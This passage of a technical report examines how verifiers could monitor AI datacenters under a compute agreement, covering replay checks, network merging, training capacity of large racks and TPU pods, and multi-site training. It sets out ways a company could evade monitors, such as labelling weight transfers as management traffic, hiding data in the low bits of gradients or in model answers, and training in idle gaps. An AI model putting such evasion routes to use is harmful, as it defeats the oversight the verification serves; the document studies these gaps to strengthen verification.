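
Honest faults also increase the number of checks needed to detect cheating. Suppose they cause 0.1% of replays to fail, and cheating causes another 0.1% to fail. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would expect about three failures a day from an honest company and six from a cheating one, which is too small a difference to support an accusation. After 30 days the expected totals would be 96 and 192, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

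A verifier who checks the results every day will eventually see many mismatches by chance. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, so a new model, different software or a change in what customers ask may require recalibration. If the company hid data in its answers during calibration, the extra mismatches would be counted as normal, so the verifier would have to calibrate on machines that the company doesn't control.

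## How merging networks affects verification

Many of the checks described so far rely on separate networks. For example, a tap on the storage network can reveal an undeclared model because weights normally arrive over that network. But engineers have good reasons to merge networks, since shared switches cost less and larger groups of closely connected chips run large models faster. "Convergence" can refer to any of four changes, and each weakens different evidence.

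| Change | Extent by late 2026 | Evidence that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and management traffic share switches | Common in published designs, which still keep scale-out separate | A cable's position as a sign of what it carries |
| Ethernet replaces other kinds of link | Well advanced for scale-out, just beginning for scale-up | The type of cable or switch as a sign of its purpose |
| Scale-up networks grow | 72 GPUs in current racks, 576 dies planned, over 9,000 chips in Google's pods | Taps and bandwidth caps on the scale-out network |
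| Several datacenters work on one job | Some use by large developers, with new products in trials | Light edge traffic as a sign that a site trains nothing jointly with others |

### Storage and management on shared switches

The basic unit in NVIDIA's design for GB200 systems is eight racks of 72 GPUs each. Storage and in-band management share the same Ethernet switches, partly to save money. The switches keep the two separate with VXLAN, which wraps each packet in another packet labeled with a virtual network's number. The out-of-band network has its own small switches, but they connect to the same upper layer of switches as storage and in-band management. An inspector tracing cables would therefore find only three separate networks: scale-up, scale-out, and one for everything else.

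A tap can read the virtual network's number, but the company controls the switch settings that assign that number and could therefore send model weights labelled as management traffic.

The design also gives the company's outside network routes to the out-of-band network and the building's cooling and power controls. Staff elsewhere could reach the control processors through the same uplinks that carry customers' prompts, unless a firewall blocks that access. A verifier would have to include those routes in its record of the edge.

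Other vendors merge similar networks. Nokia combines storage with the frontend network, and Cisco's GB300 rack design has a "converged" network for traffic entering and leaving the machines. NVIDIA, Nokia and Cisco all keep the scale-out network separate in these designs, so gradients still travel over separate cables.

In NVIDIA's racks, storage traffic and other traffic start to mix at the first switch. Each tray of four GPUs has four 200-gigabit Ethernet ports, and NVIDIA reserves two of them for storage. A verifier who taps a cable between the tray and the switch can therefore still use the cable's position as evidence of what it carries, but a verifier who taps above the switch cannot.

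### The pod with separate and shared networks

Suppose each of the pod's 32 machines has eight scale-out ports of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), plus two storage ports and two in-band ports of 200 Gb/s each, much as in NVIDIA's B200 design. The table shows how many links could carry each kind of traffic without contradicting the company's wiring plan, and the combined capacity of those links in each direction, in terabits per second (Tb/s).

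| Traffic to record | All networks separate | Storage and in-band merged | Scale-out merged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and commands | 64 links, 12.8 Tb/s | 128 links, 25.6 Tb/s | 384 links, 128 Tb/s |
| Weights, datasets and checkpoints | 64 links, 12.8 Tb/s | 128 links, 25.6 Tb/s | 384 links, 128 Tb/s |
| Gradients | 256 links, 102.4 Tb/s | 256 links, 102.4 Tb/s | 384 links, 128 Tb/s |

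If the networks are separate, a file of weights on an in-band cable is evidence of a false declaration. A merged network normally carries such files, so the verifier has to find out which weights were sent and why.

Merging also makes complete recording more expensive. Cankaya's figures for edge recorders are 400 Gb/s and $5,000 per processor. At those rates, covering the 64 storage links at full speed would take 32 processors and cost $160,000. Covering all 384 links would take 320 processors and cost $1.6 million, or about 13% of the price of a $12 million pod. Cankaya suggests limiting how many storage links the company may fill at once. Applying such a limit to a fully merged network would reduce the cost but also slow training.

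The published designs correspond to the middle column. They double the number of links to account for weights and prompts, but leave gradient sampling unchanged.

### Ethernet on every link

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a specialised network technology, for scale-out and Ethernet for storage or management. An InfiniBand switch doesn't forward Ethernet packets, so staff can't join the two networks just by moving a few plugs, which helps inspectors a little. If both networks use Ethernet, staff might need only a spare cable and a change of settings to join them.

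The distinction is disappearing. Pure Storage, which sells storage for NVIDIA's systems, describes one version of the B300 design built around Ethernet and another that uses InfiniBand to connect the GPUs. In *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures*, Shah (2026) presents Ethernet as the technology for links within racks, between racks and between datacenters. Shah works for Broadcom, which sells Ethernet chips, so his slides are better evidence of the company's plans than of what operators have installed.

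Ethernet has made less progress in scale-up networks. In June 2025, the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, described the competing standards. The UALink 1.0 standard lets up to 1,024 AI chips read and write each other's memory, and uses Ethernet's physical signalling. Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet instead puts memory commands inside Ethernet packets. A third group, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, was adding flow control and a way to resend damaged data on each link. APNIC expected the first UALink switches to take at least another 18 months, so until the end of 2026 or later. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (July 2026) introduced Helios, a rack in which 72 GPUs communicate through a version of UALink that runs over Ethernet.

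Even if all links use Ethernet, operators have reason to keep the scale-up network separate. APNIC estimates that a switch built for both scale-up and scale-out would delay data by about 200 nanoseconds, compared with 100 for an Ethernet switch built only for scale-up and 75 for a UALink switch. A request and its reply would take about 27% longer through the dual-purpose switch than through the UALink switch. Removing features to reduce the delay would make the switch unsuitable for other networks.

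Newer Ethernet cards also make tapping harder by spreading a transfer over several paths. Broadcom's Thor Ultra card chooses a path for each packet and can divide traffic among up to eight parallel networks. A recorder connected to one of them might capture only an eighth of a gradient. That could still be enough to match the gradient with a declared job, because even a small part of it contains thousands of numbers. The packets also carry information about where the data belongs in memory, which would help the verifier reassemble the pieces. Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Thor Ultra can encrypt traffic on the card, so operators who don't use NVIDIA's network equipment may also start to encrypt their internal links.

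### Larger scale-up networks

In the company's pod, any job that uses more than eight GPUs has to send data over the scale-out network. If the company replaced the pod with four 72-GPU racks, a job could use up to 72 GPUs without using that network. The racks would still have one scale-out port per GPU, so the verifier would need about as many taps, but the taps would record less of the work. About 3% of the possible pairs of GPUs in the original pod can communicate without using the scale-out network, compared with 25% in the four racks.

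The hidden traffic is also much heavier. Each GPU in a GB200 rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with its neighbours, about 18 times as much as its scale-out port can carry in both directions combined. The whole rack can move about 130 terabytes per second internally, and AMD says its Helios rack can move 260. In NVIDIA's rack, these links are copper, which is hard to tap.

AMD can divide the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack into smaller groups, called vPods, and UALink has a similar feature. Software defines the boundaries of these groups, so even if a verifier required small groups, the company could change them as easily as it could change virtual networks.

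Copper limits how far these networks can grow. Vallis (2025), in *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters*, calculates that connecting 144 GPUs to their switches would take 10,368 high-speed lanes. Adding a second layer would triple the number of switches and require another 10,368 lanes. Optical links can run farther than copper, but Vallis estimates that standard plug-in optical parts for a 288-GPU group would cost about $18 million. Cheaper optics would allow larger groups, but would also replace some copper with fibre that a verifier might be able to tap.

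Google's latest TPU pods already use copper to connect the chips within small blocks and fibre to connect the blocks. Because the fibre links have little light to spare for a splitter, the pods are the clearest current example of a scale-up network that is hard to tap but too large for verifiers to ignore.

### What one group could train unseen

Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that NVIDIA's planned 576-die rack could pre-train a model then considered "frontier" by itself, but gave no calculation. The amount of computing a group can do is

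total operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that training achieves. The calculation assumes 40% utilisation, which is typical for large training runs, and a period of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

NVIDIA gives a speed of 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for eight B200 GPUs at 8-bit precision, which is 9 × 10¹⁵ each. NVIDIA's headline speeds often include a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and developers rarely use it to train large models. Half the figure is therefore more realistic. For a rack of 72:

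72 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table uses NVIDIA's figure of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for the 576-die rack, which the company gave for 8-bit training when it announced the design in March 2025. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each GPU package contains four, so the rack would hold 144 packages. The table uses Google's figure of 4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for the TPU pod, which has 9,216 Ironwood chips. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

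| Scale-up group | Operations in 90 days | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-GPU B200 rack | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 0.2% | 122 years |
| Planned 576-die rack | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 78% | 3% | 8 years |
| Pod of 9,216 TPUs | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 times | 26% | 11 months |

Cankaya's claim about the 576-die rack therefore holds only for the frontier of 2023. The rack could match GPT-4's training in just under four months, but Grok 4 was already nine months old when he wrote. Some of Grok 4's computing went into reinforcement learning, but even if that share was half, pre-training alone would take the rack four years. To match all of Grok 4's training in 90 days, a company would need about 32 of these racks, which would have to exchange gradients over links that a verifier can tap or limit.

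His similar claim about TPU pods is more plausible. One pod could match Grok 4 in less than a year without sending any gradients over links between pods. That might be too slow for a developer in a race, but a state that valued secrecy more than speed might be willing to wait.

Memory is unlikely to prevent such runs. Cankaya cites about 150 terabytes of fast memory for the 576-die rack, compared with 13.5 terabytes for a GB200 rack. Lucid estimates that training takes 8 bytes of memory per weight, so 150 terabytes would be enough for a model with nearly 19 trillion weights.

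The totals also understate what a single rack could achieve, because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing. DeepSeek-R1's base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A 72-GPU rack would need almost ten months for this, the 576-die rack 19 days, and the TPU pod just over two days. If an agreement is meant to prevent training at this level, the verifier must monitor every large scale-up group.

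These figures could be too high or too low by a factor of two or more. Training at 16-bit precision would roughly halve the speed, and hardware failures would reduce it further. The 576-die rack is also unproven in use. But none of these uncertainties is large enough to close the 32-fold gap between that rack and Grok 4.

### Several datacenters on one job

Developers may train one model at several sites because no single site has enough power or space. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several datacenters. Network companies call this "scale-across". *AI is Ready. Network is Not!* (Ashrafi, Sugiyama and Fukumitsu, 2026) defines it as scale-out plus long distance.

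They work for 1Finity, a Fujitsu company that is developing a network card for such links. In its laboratory tests, a conventional card slowed as the distance increased to 200 km, while 1Finity's did not. The company has started trials with partners but says the physical connections between sites need more attention. AMD also offers a single network card for links within and between datacenters.

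Joint training weakens the case for recording everything at the edge, which depends on edge traffic being light. Cankaya estimates that a 200,000-GPU site serving text has about 600 Gb/s of edge traffic. A single 1Finity card can send up to 800 Gb/s. To store a year of traffic at that rate, the prover would need about 113,000 of the 28-terabyte drives assumed earlier, costing €56 million. For a busy link, the verifier would probably have to check random samples instead.

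Gradients also leave much more room for hidden messages than text does. Suppose the link carries 16-bit numbers and the verifier's replay can't reproduce the last bit of each. The company could replace those bits with other data and send up to 50 Gb/s. That is more than 1,000 times the worst-case estimate for messages hidden in a 200,000-GPU site's answers, and enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three minutes. Exact replay would close this channel, but it is harder for training than for serving.

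Delay is another problem. The edge recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed might hold packets for 10 milliseconds, the same delay that 2,000 km of extra fibre would add. Training jobs that exchange gradients every ten seconds could probably tolerate this, but it would disrupt jobs that split each calculation between sites.

The verifier could treat two joined datacenters as one site, record the traffic at both ends of the link, and compare hashes of the two recordings. If the hashes match, the data arrived unchanged. The company could still place a splitter along the route and send a copy to a third site. Guards can protect a short cable between two buildings, but not 100 km of buried fibre. The verifier would need encryption that the company couldn't undo outside the two sites, and the company would need assurance that the verifier couldn't read the data either.

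### What merging makes easier

Common standards could reduce the number of tap designs needed. UALink can use existing Ethernet cables and retimers, so a maker that added a monitoring output to an Ethernet retimer might be able to sell it for both kinds of network. But Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet lets each chip designer put its own commands inside the packets, so although one tap could capture the traffic, interpreting it might take a different decoder for each brand of chip.

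The industry's move to single-mode fibre also makes links easier to tap. Faster links can also reduce the number of cables. In AMD's comparison of two optical networks for 32,000 GPUs, using links of 1.6 terabits per second instead of 800 gigabits cuts the number of cables from 256,000 to 128,000. But at the higher speed, the monitor would probably have to amplify its copy of the light.

Shared switches concentrate more traffic in a few places. In each GB200 unit, two upper switches connect all the lower switches for storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic. A verifier could put taps around those two switches instead of covering three networks separately, but would miss data that passes between trays on the same lower switch.

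If a site does no joint training with other sites, its edge remains a good place to record traffic, however its internal networks are arranged. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100-gigabit uplinks for a GB200 system and specifies single-mode fibre for them. A single recording processor of the kind Cankaya prices could handle both uplinks.

### Restoring the lost evidence

Governments could require separate wiring when they buy AI clusters or set conditions for large private ones. This would be cheapest in new buildings. In AMD's cost comparison, a switch with 128 fast ports costs about $80,000. Adding two to the company's pod just for in-band traffic would cost about $160,000, or 1.3% of the pod's price, and slower switches would cost less. NVIDIA already offers the B300 design in two versions, so buyers could reasonably ask for another. But a purchase rule would not address traffic that stays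 inside a large rack.

Monitoring that traffic would require changes to the scale-up switches. A GB200 rack has 18 switch chips, and each GPU has one link to every chip. If the GPUs spread data evenly across the chips, a monitoring port on one chip could sample the work of all 72 GPUs. However, the company could claim that the monitored chip was faulty and route traffic through the other 17, losing only about 6% of the rack's scale-up bandwidth. AMD designed its rack to keep running in this way when a path fails. Every switch chip would therefore need a monitoring port, and the verifier would choose among them at random.

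Open standards might make such ports easier to obtain, because several companies could build switches that have them. But APNIC estimates that the first switches appear 18 months to two years after a standard is published, so a port added to a standard in late 2026 would probably not reach datacenters until 2028, and older racks would still lack one. AMD's management software already gives operators a live view of the switches, but a rival would have no more reason to trust it than other telemetry.

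Taps at more levels of the network can recover some of what shared switches hide. Tapping every Ethernet port on the 144 trays of a full GB200 unit would cover 576 links. Tapping beside the file servers would cover only about 16 links of 800 Gb/s, but could miss weights that one tray sends directly to another. Each tray has about 15 terabytes of local disk space, enough for 11 copies of DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight, so any tray could act as an undeclared file server.

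The same disks limit what inspectors can learn from storage taps about training inside one rack. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model would take up about 30 terabytes, and the 18 trays in a rack can store 276 terabytes. A company could load the text before the taps were installed and save its checkpoints locally. Inspectors could check and erase the disks first, or require the company to remove them. Removing them would slow some jobs, because operators use the disks to avoid repeated transfers over the network.

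If the disks started empty, the company would have to bring the training text in past a recorder. Bringing in 30 terabytes over 90 days would require 3.8 megabytes per second. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU pod receives about 1.8 megabytes of prompts per second, so disguising the training text as prompts would roughly triple the pod's incoming text. Getting the finished model out would be much harder. At the 51,000 bits per second that the company might hide in a pod's answers, sending DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly seven years.

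Cankaya expects edge and storage records to become more important as copper networks grow. These records can also help account for a rack's time, because a rack that spends 90 days training at full speed can't also serve customers at full speed. If the edge record shows few answers from a rack and the company says the rack was idle, a sealed power meter can test that claim, since a GB200 rack in full use draws about 150 kilowatts. The check is weaker for a rack that is half busy serving customers, because the company could train in the gaps and report that its serving software was inefficient.
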